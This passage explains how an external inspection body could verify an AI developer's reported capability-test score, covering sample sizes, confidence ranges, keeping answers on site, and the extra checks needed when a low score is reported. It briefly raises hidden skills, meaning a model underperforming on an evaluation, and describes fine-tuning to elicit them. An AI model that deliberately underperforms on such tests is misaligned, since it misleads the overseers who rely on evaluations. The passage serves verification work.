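The body also needs enough tasks. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of such problems, a score of 71 means the model's true success rate is probably between about 62% and 80%, all above the threshold. If the inspectors repeated only 20 tasks and the model completed 14, the range would be about 50% to 90%, and they couldn't be confident that the model had crossed the threshold. Each extra task makes the result more reliable but gives foreigners another answer to learn from. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the answers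 on site and letting the inspectors take away only the score.

If the developer reported 45 instead of 71, it would have to give inspectors much more access. They would need to confirm the model's fingerprint, use their own questions and perhaps train the model further to look for hidden skills. Even then, the body could confirm only that this version scored below 60 on that test, because someone might later get the model to do better.
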